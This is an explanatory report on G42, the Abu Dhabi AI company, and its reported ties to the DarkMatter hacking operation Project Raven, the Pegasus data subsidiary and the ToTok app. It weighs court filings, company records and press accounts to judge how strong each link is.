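# G42's links to UAE surveillance companies, from DarkMatter to ToTok, and its role as a host of US AI

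## The companies, people and agencies involved

G42, short for Group 42, is an artificial intelligence and cloud-computing holding company founded in 2018 and based in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its subsidiaries run data centres, train language models, analyse data for governments, operate satellites and own hospitals. TIME's *Sheik Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, a profile of G42's chairman, describes its businesses as "ranging from biotechnology to surveillance". Core42, its cloud and computing subsidiary, sells processing power. This makes G42 a host, meaning a company that owns or runs a data centre containing someone else's chips, models or data. Microsoft and OpenAI both work with G42 in the Emirates, and the US government has approved the sale of advanced American chips to it.

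Reporters and US officials have tied G42 to DarkMatter, an Emirati contractor that hacked dissidents and journalists for the UAE government, and to ToTok, a calling app that US officials described as a spying tool. These ties are through people, subsidiaries and shareholdings, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Who is who

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan (often spelled Tahnoun) chairs G42. He is a son of the UAE's founder and a brother of its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, and has been the country's national security adviser since 2016.

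Peng Xiao, a software executive who studied in the United States, is G42's group chief executive. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) still gave him that title in October 2026. According to The Wire China, he became chief executive of Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, in 2015.

The Signals Intelligence Agency intercepts communications for the UAE. It began in 2012 as the National Electronic Security Authority, or NESA, and official descriptions present its work as almost entirely defensive. ICP's *National E-Security Authority*, a page from the federal identity and ports authority, lists protecting networks, setting security standards and fighting online fraud. Cyber Policy Portal's *Signals Intelligence Agency (SIA)*, an entry in a database kept by the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the same protective duties and a vaguer one,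 "developing, amending and using the necessary means" in electronic security.

*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), by two former US Justice Department lawyers, calls NESA the UAE's version of the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. It relies on Reuters, whose reporters interviewed nine former members of the hacking team that worked for NESA. The former members said that the team's defensive purpose was a cover story and that its real job was to collect intelligence by breaking into devices. The official description may well be accurate, but it leaves out this intelligence work.

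DarkMatter took over Project Raven, a government hacking operation staffed partly by former US intelligence employees. Pegasus was DarkMatter's data-analysis company. Pax AI is an Abu Dhabi data-mining firm that press reports describe as Pegasus under a new name. ToTok is a free messaging and calling app released in 2019. The app stores named Breej Holding as its developer.

### What "private company" means in Abu Dhabi

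G42 is legally a private company, with shareholders, a board, and no stock exchange listing of its own. In Abu Dhabi, being private does not imply that a company is independent of the government, although readers in the United States or Europe are likely to assume it does.

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family. The ruler of Abu Dhabi is also the country's president, and his relatives hold posts in government, state funds and business at the same time. Sheikh Tahnoon is the clearest example. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* lists his positions. He is national security adviser and, since 2023, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with assets of over $1 trillion by outside estimates; ADQ, a holding company with interests in energy, food, healthcare and logistics; and the country's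 largest bank. He also chairs two conglomerates, International Holding Company and Royal Group, the latter with more than 60 companies, as well as G42 and MGX, a technology investment firm that G42 helped to found in 2024. Whale Hunting's newsletter piece *Doing Business with Sheikh Tahnoon* describes the conglomerates as "affiliated and intermixed" beyond anyone's ability to untangle them.

He also chairs the council that develops Abu Dhabi's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Xiao is a member too, according to *Peng Xiao*, a biography on the website of Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, whose board he chairs. So the chairman and the chief executive of G42 both help make the policy under which the company operates.

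Other G42 staff also hold or have held government posts. G42's *Find out more about us, our people, and our vision of AI* describes the head of its international arm, Mansoor Al Mansoori, as a member of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, and a former board member of the telecoms regulator. Its chief legal and compliance officer came from ADQ and was earlier general counsel of the Abu Dhabi Executive Office. The government also publishes news of G42's board meetings. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, a press release about the company's year-end review, lists Jassem Mohamed Bu Ataba Al Zaabi, who chairs the emirate's finance department, as a director. An older Gulf States Newsletter item named a Jassem Al-Zaabi as director general of NESA, but the shared name does not establish that they are the same man. Settling that would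 require a biography or an official record.

Calling DarkMatter "private" reveals little about its ties to the UAE government. The US Department of Justice's 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a deal to drop charges if the defendants keep its terms, describes the Emirati company as "privately held". But it also says that the manager of DarkMatter's American staff took "orders and taskings" from a UAE government agency.

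These links do not make every G42 contract a government action. Microsoft and the US investment firm Silver Lake own minority stakes and have people on the board, and a shared chairman does not prove that a spy agency can read a company's servers. But G42's status as a private company does not settle who can give it orders.

### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

The best source for the early DarkMatter dates is the Justice Department's agreement. Several later dates come from *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by the Democratic minority on the US Senate Banking Committee. The Democrats accuse the Trump administration of corruption and chose events that support that accusation. The latest entry draws on Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, an article in an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

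| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, does cyber work for the UAE under a US State Department export approval. |
| 2015 | Peng Xiao becomes chief executive of Pegasus, according to The Wire China. |
| December 2015 to February 2016 | The UAE government moves CyberPoint's contracts to DarkMatter. |
| February 2016 | Sheikh Tahnoon becomes national security adviser. |
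| 2018 | G42 opens in Abu Dhabi. |
| 2019 | ToTok appears in the app stores. |
| December 2019 | The New York Times reports US officials' view that ToTok is a spying tool; Apple and Google remove it from their stores. |
| April 2021 | Silver Lake invests $800 million in G42 for a minority stake. |
| September 2021 | Three former DarkMatter managers admit their part in the hacking operation in a deal with US prosecutors. |
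| November 2023 | The New York Times reports US officials' concern about G42's dealings with Chinese companies. |
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42. |
| January 2025 | A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, according to the Wall Street Journal. |
| May 2025 | The US and the UAE reach a preliminary deal on 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, by Senate Banking Democrats' account. |
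| May 2025 | G42, OpenAI and four other companies announce Stargate UAE, a large AI data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. |
| August 2025 | A US judge lets part of a Saudi activist's lawsuit against DarkMatter go ahead. |
| November 2025 | The US Commerce Department authorises exports to G42 equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. |
| February 2026 | G42 announces a framework for controlling US-made chips, as part of a State Department supply-chain programme. |
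| July 2026 | The US raises the UAE's export status and lets approved exporters send G42 certain AI chips without a licence for each sale. |

DarkMatter took over the hacking operation about two years before G42 existed, so G42 cannot have started it. But the two companies did overlap, since the conduct that the three managers admitted continued until at least November 2019, about a year after G42 went into business.

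### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence on the links between these companies comes from court documents, company filings, technical analysis, unnamed officials and denials. These sources differ a good deal in what they can prove.

Court documents are the strongest evidence, but they vary in strength. In the 2021 agreement, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke swore that the attached account of their work was accurate and agreed never to contradict it publicly, which makes it about as strong as evidence gets on what the three men did. The agreement does not bind their employer, which did not sign it. Prosecutors call the employer only "U.A.E. CO"; other sources, such as Van Grack and Folio, identify it as DarkMatter.

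Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, is suing DarkMatter and the same three men over the hacking of her phone. Judge Karin Immergut allowed some of her claims and rejected others in the US District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). EFF, a digital-rights group that represents Alhathloul, reported that the claims under US anti-hacking law survived. A judge deciding whether a complaint states a valid claim assumes its factual allegations are true, so Immergut did not find that DarkMatter hacked anyone. DarkMatter Group (2025) filed its formal answer that October, the step at which a defendant must respond to the allegations one by one. The complaint and the answer each give one side's account.

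Company records include share registers, licences, stock-market prospectuses and a company's official account of its own history. They can establish who owned or ran a business on paper on a given date, but not who gave the orders or what a product did with its users' data. The company cannot easily disown them later, though a registered owner may be holding shares for somebody else. Omissions from these records are weak evidence. For example, G42's biography of Xiao mentions his years at the software firm MicroStrategy and leaves out Pegasus, but this does not amount to a denial that he worked there.

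In a technical analysis of an app, a researcher reads its code, checks which permissions it requests and records the traffic it sends. This can establish what data leaves a phone and which server receives it, and other researchers with the same version of the app can repeat the work. Researchers cannot tell from the app alone whether an intelligence officer reads the data after it reaches the server. An app without malicious code can still be used for surveillance, since an ordinary messaging service already collects contacts and, if the user permits it, location.

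Unnamed officials may know things that outsiders can't find out, because they have seen intercepted messages or classified assessments. But readers can't check their claims, and the officials may be serving a policy or be wrong. Anonymous former employees who talk to reporters pose much the same problem, although an account is more credible when nine of them give it than when one does.

Senate Banking Democrats write that Xiao "previously ran" a social media app which American intelligence agencies had identified as a spy tool. The words about the spy tool are quoted from a November 2023 New York Times article, so the Senate report adds no new evidence. Details also vary between accounts. The Wire China says Xiao and G42 "were also involved in the creation" of ToTok, which is different from running it. Outlook India, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation into Sheikh Tahnoon and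 the CIA, puts President Trump's inauguration in January 2026, a year late.

A denial puts a company's position on record. An accused company has a reason to deny a charge whether it is true or false, so a denial alone settles little. Silence is not an admission either. A specific denial, such as "We have never owned shares in that firm", is more useful because it can be checked against a register and the speaker has something to lose if it is false. Combs reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, dismissed some commentary on the July 2026 export decision as "inaccurate". How much weight that carries depends on any particulars he gave. A narrow denial is also worth reading closely for the claims it does not dispute.

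### Two confusions of name

Xiao, G42's chief executive, once led Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary that analysed large collections of data. The subsidiary has no connection with the Pegasus spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments for breaking into individual phones. The two are easy to confuse because both come up in stories about surveillance in the Gulf.

ToTok, the calling app, is separate from TikTok, the Chinese-founded video app. Sheikh Tahnoon's companies have invested in both, which adds to the confusion. A fund associated with G42 held a $100 million stake in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, for a few months from late 2023. MGX took a 15% stake in TikTok's US business in January 2026, according to Senate Banking Democrats. The allegations of Emirati spying through a calling app concern only ToTok.

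## What DarkMatter did and what US courts have established

Most public knowledge of Project Raven comes from two sources. The first is a Reuters investigation published in January 2019, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former members and named some of the people the team had hacked. The second is a sworn statement from September 2021, in which three of the operation's managers admitted their part in it to US prosecutors. The statement names no victims, but it describes the organisation, the money and the tools in much more detail.

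### From CyberPoint to DarkMatter

The operation began under CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor that supplied cyber services and training to a UAE government agency from about 2009. One of its contracts was codenamed Raven. According to the managers' agreement with the US Department of Justice, many of the Raven team had worked for US intelligence agencies, and the team operated separately from the CyberPoint staff who defended Emirati networks. Reuters reported that the Raven team worked in a converted mansion in Abu Dhabi, which they called the Villa.

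US law treats this kind of help to a foreign government as the export of a defence service, so CyberPoint needed the State Department's approval. The last version of that approval, signed in 2014, barred anyone covered by it from targeting Americans, US companies or anyone inside the United States. It also required CyberPoint to get clearance from a US agency before releasing any material about hacking.

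Accounts differ on how much hacking the approval allowed. Alhathloul alleges in her lawsuit, according to a summary by the US District Court for the District of Oregon, that the licences covered only defensive work. The 2021 agreement implies that they allowed more, since prosecutors wrote in it that the team had to follow the licence terms to provide its "contracted" hacking services lawfully. If that is right, the State Department had approved some form of offensive work, within limits that no longer applied once the team changed employers.

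Between December 2015 and February 2016, the UAE government moved its cyber contracts to DarkMatter. The Emirati company did not have enough hacking expertise of its own, so it hired CyberPoint's managers at higher pay. Marc Baier had run CyberPoint's Middle East programmes, Ryan Adams had been a mission director, and Daniel Gericke had led projects. They became founding members of DarkMatter's Cyber Intelligence-Operations (CIO) group and kept working in the same building, on the same terminals.

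CyberPoint's staff and lawyers had warned the three men, in writing and in person, that they would need their own US licence to do the same work for DarkMatter. None applied for one. For two months employees of both companies worked side by side, and the new DarkMatter managers got former colleagues to reveal details that CyberPoint's licence protected, although some of those colleagues objected.

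In its 2025 answer to the lawsuit, DarkMatter Group admits that the three men became its employees. It denies the paragraph alleging that it took over Project Raven, and says it "seconded", or lent, employees to the UAE government as a contractor. Pre-trial testimony gives this account some support. In depositions cited in the court's opinion, witnesses said the men were on loan to a government CIO group while keeping their DarkMatter email addresses and benefits. The 2021 sworn statement, however, describes CIO as the foreign employees within DarkMatter. In both accounts, DarkMatter employed the hackers and the government received their work, but the accounts differ on whose operation it was.

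### How an operation ran

The process began with a request from a UAE state agency, and Baier's duties included taking its orders. Prosecutors do not name the agency, but Reuters identified the team's client as NESA, the forerunner of the Signals Intelligence Agency. Adams admitted that he briefed the unnamed agency's leaders on how the team was carrying out operations against people and organisations they had approved as targets.

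The team then bought or wrote exploits for the break-in, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. They rented servers around the world under false or stolen identities, paid for many in Bitcoin routed through services that hide its origin, and opened hundreds of fake accounts with US technology companies. All this made an attack hard to trace to Abu Dhabi.

Some attacks used deceptive emails with malicious attachments, and others used guessed or stolen passwords. The team often went after a target by breaking into the accounts of relatives, employees or associates. Former members told Reuters that the Americans usually prepared an attack and an Emirati colleague launched it, so that the Americans could deny responsibility.

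Stolen data went to servers that CIO controlled. Staff decrypted it where necessary and passed it to UAE government agencies for analysis. Baier relayed updates to the agency that had set the task. The managers admitted that this work gave access to data from thousands of targets.

### Karma

The team's best-known tool was Karma, a system for breaking into iPhones. It was a "zero-click" tool, meaning it worked without the phone's owner doing anything. The Justice Department's text refers only to "U.S. Company Two", which Reuters and Alhathloul's complaint identify as Apple.

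Karma was built on an exploit that Baier bought from a US company in May 2016, for which DarkMatter paid about $750,000. The seller had designed it to display a notice on the victim's phone and to give access without collecting anything. CIO staff modified it, added spyware and routed the traffic through servers that concealed its source. An Apple update made Karma less effective in September 2016. The following month Baier bought a second, more advanced exploit in a package costing over $1.3 million, and the version built on it succeeded in 90 to 95% of attempts. Another update made that version less effective in August 2017, but both versions still worked on phones whose owners had not installed the new software.

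A compromised phone automatically sent its stored data to CIO, including emails, text messages, passwords and login tokens, the codes that keep a user signed in to a service. The team could use the tokens to enter the victim's online accounts, including some on servers in the United States. Reuters reported that Karma also collected photographs and location data, but could not be used to listen to calls.

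The managers admitted to thousands of operations with the two versions. The agreement's figure of "tens of millions" of devices is the number of phones the system could reach.

In its 2025 answer to the lawsuit, DarkMatter contradicts its former managers' account on several points. Each row below compares one of the managers' admissions with DarkMatter's response to the matching allegation.

| Subject | Managers' sworn statement, 2021 | DarkMatter's answer, 2025 |
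|---|---|---|
| The CyberPoint contracts | The UAE moved them to the company by February 2016 | Denied |
| The first exploit | Baier bought it on the company's behalf | Denied |
| Payment for it | The company sent about $750,000 to the seller's US bank account | Claims not to know |
| Karma | CIO staff built and ran it under the managers' direction | Denied as far as it concerns DarkMatter |

A formal denial applies to a whole paragraph of a complaint, so DarkMatter may object to only part of each paragraph it denied. But it is odd for a company not to know whether it spent $750,000, even if it has since broken up and may have lost its records. The managers' sworn version deserves more weight, because contradicting it in public could have revived the criminal charges against them.

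### The targets

Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner, is among the best-documented targets. Reuters reported that the team called him Egret. It also reviewed a September 2013 presentation in which the team showed NESA officials material taken from his computer, including emails about a planned protest. An Emirati court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018. The presentation was made under CyberPoint, more than two years before DarkMatter took over, so it is evidence against Project Raven and the UAE government more than against DarkMatter. Reuters also named Rori Donaghy, a British journalist who wrote about human rights in the Emirates, as a target.

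The Karma targets that Reuters listed date from the DarkMatter period. They were the emir of Qatar, a senior Turkish official, Oman's foreign minister and Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni activist who shared the 2011 Nobel Peace Prize. Most governments that can spy on foreign leaders do so, but Karman held no government office. Her inclusion suggests that the UAE treated peaceful critics and rival governments as the same kind of target.

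The evidence about Americans comes largely from Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst who worked on the team under both CyberPoint and DarkMatter. She told Reuters that after the move to DarkMatter she came across a page of an American's passport in the team's files. Her managers said that the team had collected it by mistake and would delete it. She then found more American names, three of them described as journalists, on a list of targeting requests meant for Emirati staff. The list shows that someone requested surveillance of these people, but not that a break-in followed. CyberPoint's 2014 licence would have prohibited such requests.

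DarkMatter denied the whole account. In a letter to Mozilla in February 2019, its chief executive, Karim Sabbagh, wrote that the company had only ever done defensive cyber work. That contradicts the facts Baier, Adams and Gericke later swore to, unless the work of employees on loan to the government does not count as DarkMatter's.

### The 2021 agreement

Prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to break the laws on exporting military technology and services, because they had worked for DarkMatter without a US licence. They also charged the men with conspiring to commit computer fraud and use stolen login details. The men never stood trial, because prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the men kept to the terms of the agreement for three years.

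Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. Each sum matches the minimum that the man had gained from the work after US income tax. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* gives the total as $1.685 million. Its headline is slightly wrong, because the agreement records that Gericke had served in the US military but never in an intelligence agency. No UAE official or company with UAE government contracts could reimburse the men without the prosecutors' consent.

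The men had to leave any job with the UAE's security services or their contractors within 60 days. They also had to cooperate with the FBI, disclose their assets and get prosecutors' approval before taking any job connected with hacking. They are barred for life from holding a US security clearance again and from working for a UAE security agency or a private company that does its hacking.

The men accepted the statement of facts as correct but noted that each of them may not have known all of it at the time. Adams had left the hacking group by December 2017 and said he did not know what it did afterwards. Prosecutors described the statement as the minimum needed to support the charges, so a name or event missing from it means little. It leaves out whether any target was a journalist or a dissident.

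It also establishes nothing about G42. The public text does not mention G42, Peng Xiao or the Pegasus data subsidiary, and the managers did not say which companies, if any, helped to analyse the stolen data. Prosecutors blacked out several company names in the list of employers that the men must avoid, and the list also covers "associated, related, or successor entities" of those companies. G42 may or may not be among the redacted names. Even if it were, that would show only that prosecutors wanted the men kept away from the company, not that it hacked anyone.

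### Alhathloul's lawsuit

Loujain Alhathloul is known for campaigning against Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving and its male guardianship system. She learned from a Reuters report in late 2019 that the team had targeted her, and she sued DarkMatter, Baier, Adams and Gericke in December 2021.

Her complaint alleges that DarkMatter used Karma to take data from her iPhone, tracked her location and gave her the codename Purple Sword. In March 2018 UAE officers arrested her and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where, she alleges, interrogators tortured her in a secret prison and mentioned details of her private messages. The Saudi charges against her also referred to her contacts with human rights groups abroad. Those details suggest that somebody had read her communications, but interrogators could have obtained them elsewhere, such as from a friend's phone or from her own after her arrest. She would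 need to prove at trial that they came from DarkMatter.

The main dispute so far has been whether an American court can hear the case. Judge Karin Immergut dismissed it in March 2023. One of her reasons, Courthouse News reported, was that DarkMatter had not purposefully directed its actions at the United States. Alhathloul filed a new complaint that May with more detail about the case's links to the United States. She had been in the country from November 28 to December 2, 2017, to speak at a conference, and she alleged that the defendants were taking data from her phone during those days. The complaint also gave more detail on the exploits DarkMatter had bought from US companies and the US servers it had used to conceal its activity.

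While the judge was considering this version, a federal appeals court ruling in an unrelated case, Briskin v. Shopify, made it easier for courts to hear claims about data taken over the internet. Immergut then let the main claims proceed, in an opinion that the court made public in August 2025. Those claims allege violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a conspiracy to violate it. EFF said this was the first human rights case of its kind to get so far under that law. The judge dismissed a separate claim that the three men had committed a crime against humanity, citing serious foreign policy concerns about recognising a new kind of lawsuit.

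Under the act of state doctrine, US courts avoid declaring a foreign government's official acts invalid. Immergut declined to block the conspiracy claim on that ground without a clear showing that she would have to invalidate such an act, so the defendants can raise the doctrine again.

In DarkMatter Group's *Defendants' Joint Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), the defendants asked for permission to appeal before trial. Alhathloul opposed the request on September 30 in EFF's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Joint Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal* (2025). DarkMatter filed its answer the next day. It is unclear whether the judge allowed the appeal, so the August 2025 opinion remains the best guide to the case's standing in 2026.

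In that answer, DarkMatter Group denies hacking Alhathloul's phone. It claims that it "had nothing to do with" any UAE government operation involving her and knew of none. It also argues that it "acted as an agent of the UAE" and so shares in the legal immunity that protects officials acting for a foreign state. American procedure lets defendants plead alternative defences, and these two conflict less than they seem to, because a company could lend staff to a government without learning whom they hacked.

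The immunity defence is the more revealing of the two, because in it DarkMatter argues, in its own interest, that it was working for the state. That argument does not extend to G42, which is a different company and not a party to the case. Assessing G42 would require separate evidence on whether its staff take instructions from the same agencies.

### Mozilla's refusal to trust DarkMatter's certificates

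Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, had to decide in 2019 whether DarkMatter could vouch for the identity of websites. This was more than two years before the managers' admissions.

When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate, a digital document meant to prove that the site is genuine. The browser accepts the certificate only if it traces back to a certificate authority on the browser's list of trusted issuers. This role is sensitive because a trusted authority can normally issue a certificate for any site. A dishonest authority could create a false certificate for an email service and give it to somebody who controls the local network. That person could then pose as the email service and read a user's messages without the browser showing a warning.

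DarkMatter had applied to join Mozilla's list. According to Feisty Duck's *DarkMatter from the United Arab Emirates Operates a Certificate Authority*, it could already issue certificates that browsers accepted, because it held an intermediate certificate signed by QuoVadis, an established authority. EFF asked Mozilla to reject the application. On February 22, 2019, Wayne Thayer, who was in charge of Mozilla's certificate policy, opened a public debate. Thayer (2019) explained in *DarkMatter Concerns* that the Reuters report had raised questions about both the existing certificate and the new request.

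In March, a contributor to the Tor Project's *Distrust DarkMatter Intermediate CAs*, a discussion among developers of the privacy-focused Tor Browser, pointed out that nobody had caught DarkMatter abusing its certificate. If DarkMatter issued a malicious certificate and somebody noticed, the contributor wrote, the company that had vouched for DarkMatter should revoke DarkMatter's authority, as was usual in such cases. Mozilla had to decide whether to act before that happened.

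There is a good case against waiting, because revocation, the usual remedy, depends on somebody noticing the false certificate. An attacker who used one briefly, against a handful of activists, might well go undetected. Revocation would also come too late for anyone whose messages the attacker had already read.

On July 9 Thayer recommended that Mozilla reject the application and stop trusting the certificate that DarkMatter already had. His colleague Kathleen Wilson agreed. According to Arghire's report in SecurityWeek, Thayer saw "solid arguments on both sides" but thought the risk to typical users should decide the matter, and he considered continued trust in DarkMatter a significant risk. On this view, Mozilla could act without proof that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, because credible reports of hacking made future misuse plausible and ordinary users would bear the harm.

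Several people thought this was unfair. Nadim Kobeissi, an outside critic who said he had no interest in defending DarkMatter, accused Thayer of being shortsighted and lacking intellectual rigour. Pietrosanti said he would raise the cases of other companies to see whether Mozilla treated them the same way. Replying for DarkMatter, an employee who signed as Scott asked Mozilla to reverse the decision, arguing that trusted Emirati certificates would protect the security and privacy of people in the UAE.

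Pietrosanti's objection is hard to answer, because a standard based on press reports and a judgment of risk gives the decision-maker a lot of discretion and the company no obvious way to clear its name. DarkMatter's argument is weaker, because websites in the UAE could get certificates from other authorities. DarkMatter lost some business and prestige when it was refused, but wrongly trusting it could have exposed people to arrest. That difference is a reasonable ground for acting on less than proof. The 2021 admissions confirmed the reports of hacking, although they contain nothing about certificates.

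Mozilla also left DarkMatter, which by then used the name DigitalTrust for its certificate work, the option of selling certificates under an established authority. That authority would keep the private keys and check who owned each website, so DarkMatter could not issue a false certificate by itself.

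## How a DarkMatter data unit came to G42

The best-documented link between G42 and DarkMatter is Peng Xiao, who ran DarkMatter's data-analysis subsidiary, Pegasus, before he ran G42. Some accounts also say that Pegasus moved to G42, possibly under the new name Pax AI. Company announcements establish what Pegasus sold and who led it, but the evidence that it changed its name and joined G42 is much weaker.

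### What Pegasus sold

DarkMatter (2016) announced in a December press release that Pegasus would supply Dubai Police with a "Big Data" platform, software that combines large numbers of records and searches them for patterns. Pegasus and the police had already worked together in a 12-week government programme for technology companies. Pegasus would build tools on the platform to help the police solve and prevent crime, both online and on the street.

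Pegasus called the platform "all-source", an intelligence term for combining every available type of information. The software collected, processed and analysed data, then displayed the results. The company said it could handle billions of data points a day and produce findings almost immediately. The press release does not list the records that Dubai Police planned to load. Such systems are useful to police because they join records that may reveal little on their own. Thousands of camera images combined with phone and travel records, for example, can show where a person goes and whom they meet.

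In April 2017 Pegasus agreed to develop similar products with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. According to the companies' press release (Zawya, 2017), Huawei would contribute its Public Safety Cloud and a data platform, and Pegasus the software that analysed the data. Huawei already sold police agencies cloud systems for video and command centres, so together the partners could have offered a city most of a surveillance system.

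Both announcements were of memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and do not prove that anyone installed a system. The Dubai project went further, and by February 2018 Pegasus had a "big data" contract with the city's police, according to an Associated Press (AP) report in The Washington Times (2018). In the same report, DarkMatter's founder, Faisal Al Bannai, acknowledged that questions remained about how much information the authorities should have and be able to use.

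Pegasus's advertised work differed from Project Raven's in that it organised data its customers already held or could collect themselves. Such work can still be harmful, because police who can search a whole city's records can follow a critic without hacking anything.

No public evidence connects Pegasus to the data that the Raven team stole, although a platform built to combine every kind of source would also have suited that data.

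### Peng Xiao's career

Asia Times took these dates for Xiao's education and career from his LinkedIn account. He earned a bachelor's degree at Hawaii Pacific University in 1994 and a master's at George Washington University in 1997. From 1999 to 2014 he worked at MicroStrategy, an American business analytics software company, where he was chief technology officer. He was chief executive of Pegasus from 2015 to 2018, and of G42 from 2018.

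The Dubai Police and Huawei press releases both quote Xiao as chief executive of Pegasus, which confirms the middle part of this history. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, he said he had come to the UAE almost nine years earlier to answer "a call to action from this nation" (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). That puts his arrival around the start of 2015. He also confirmed that he had given up his US citizenship to become an Emirati. By then the CIA had produced a classified report on him, according to the New York Times.

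Xiao did much the same work at all three companies. MicroStrategy analysed data for businesses and Pegasus did so for police and cities, while G42 does so for governments and companies alongside its other businesses. His experience is enough to explain why DarkMatter would have wanted him at Pegasus, and none of it involved breaking into phones.

None of the reporting on Xiao's career places him in Project Raven, and the 2021 agreement does not mention him. Nine former operatives spoke to Reuters, but only Lori Stroud agreed to be named, according to *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries*, Geo News' reprint of the investigation. The operatives were well placed to know who belonged to their team, but less so to know which other parts of DarkMatter used the material they stole.

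The public evidence does not show whether Xiao knew about the hacking. The operation was secretive. Stroud said in the Reuters investigation, reprinted by Disruptive.Asia, that when she took her job she knew little more than that it involved counterterrorism. Xiao ran a separate subsidiary and, according to the dates he gave, had left it before Reuters exposed the hacking in January 2019. But he was a senior figure in a group that did a lot of work for the UAE's security services, so it would be rash to assume he knew nothing.

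### The reported renaming as Pax AI

Pax AI came to public attention in December 2019, when the New York Times published its investigation of the calling app ToTok. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Emirati Chat App 'ToTok' From App Store for Allegedly* (2019) reported the investigation's finding that a US intelligence assessment had linked the app to Pax AI, a data-mining firm in Abu Dhabi. Engadget's *Messaging app ToTok is reportedly a spying tool for the UAE* (2019) added that Pax AI had links to DarkMatter and worked in the same building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency. DarkMatter had also been based there until shortly before then.

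The evidence linking ToTok to Pax AI comes from unnamed officials who described a classified document. The shared address is easier to verify but is weaker evidence, because companies with different owners can rent space in the same building. Neither summary identifies Pax AI as Pegasus.

Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, describes the renaming most plainly, calling Pax AI "the rebranded Pegasus entity" and identifying it as a G42 subsidiary. An unnamed author has no reputation to lose by being wrong, so the dossier is useful mainly as a lead for anyone with access to company records.

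The claim is still plausible. Pegasus and Pax AI did the same type of work in the same city, and reporters tied both to DarkMatter. G42 reportedly held shares in ToTok, and Pax AI reportedly handled its data. Common ownership would explain that connection, but so would an ordinary contract between two separate companies. A register entry showing Pegasus's change of name and its shareholders before and after would settle the matter.

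### How DarkMatter broke up

In October 2019 Al Bannai announced that he was concluding agreements to sell all the group's "assets and capabilities" in the UAE and abroad to several buyers, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *DarkMatter Group Announces Multi-Party Agreements To Divest All Assets* (2019). He expected to complete the sales and give up his own stake by the end of the year. The announcement did not name the buyers or give prices. It presented the sale as the result of five successful years and did not mention the hacking.

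Bill Marczak, a senior research fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, gave a different explanation in *ToTok, Part 2*, a Cybereason podcast episode about who was behind the app. He said the Reuters report had apparently led the UAE authorities to reorganise DarkMatter and send its units to various other companies.

The timing fits Marczak's view, since the announcement came nine months after the Reuters report and three months after Mozilla refused to trust DarkMatter's certificates. The two accounts are also compatible, because the government could have wanted DarkMatter broken up and left the owner to arrange the sales. In both accounts, the pieces went to more than one company.

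DarkMatter had earlier organised itself around cyber security, digital transformation, education and government, according to Security MEA's *DarkMatter remodels its business*. The absence of data analysis from that list may mean Pegasus had already left, but "digital transformation" is broad enough to have included it. A DarkMatter Group press release (2019), issued about three months before Al Bannai's announcement, still listed "defense and intelligence" first among the sectors the company served.

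The clearest evidence of where DarkMatter's business went after the break-up points to Digital14, another Emirati company. By 2021 Digital14 had taken over DarkMatter's cyber activities and was distributing a secure communications system called Katim, according to exl.pages.dev's *Project Raven*, which appears to be a copy of a Wikipedia article. That is a poor source by itself, but the 2018 AP report also connects Katim to DarkMatter. In it, Al Bannai presented Katim, a secure mobile phone whose name he translated as "silence", as one of DarkMatter's signature products. If Digital14 was selling it three years later, at least that part of the business had probably changed hands.

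Tracing Katim does not show where the hackers went. The conduct the three managers admitted continued until at least November 2019, so some of the work was still under way when Al Bannai announced the sale. It is also unclear who took over the Dubai police contract, or whether CPX, an Emirati cybersecurity company, received any of DarkMatter's staff or customers. DarkMatter Group still existed as a legal entity in 2025, when it was defending itself against Loujain Alhathloul's lawsuit.

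### What reached G42

Marczak said in the podcast that G42 appeared to have "received this unit which used to be a unit of DarkMatter". He did not name the unit, but he probably meant the data-analysis business, because he had just described G42 as an artificial intelligence company. He also did not say what he based the claim on, although he had spent a long time tracing the companies behind ToTok through public records.

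The podcast's narrator makes the much stronger claim that G42 "is largely comprised of government hackers". Marczak did not say this in the episode, and it does not follow from what he did say. Even if G42 took over all of Pegasus, it would have gained people who analysed data for police forces, which is a different job from breaking into phones.

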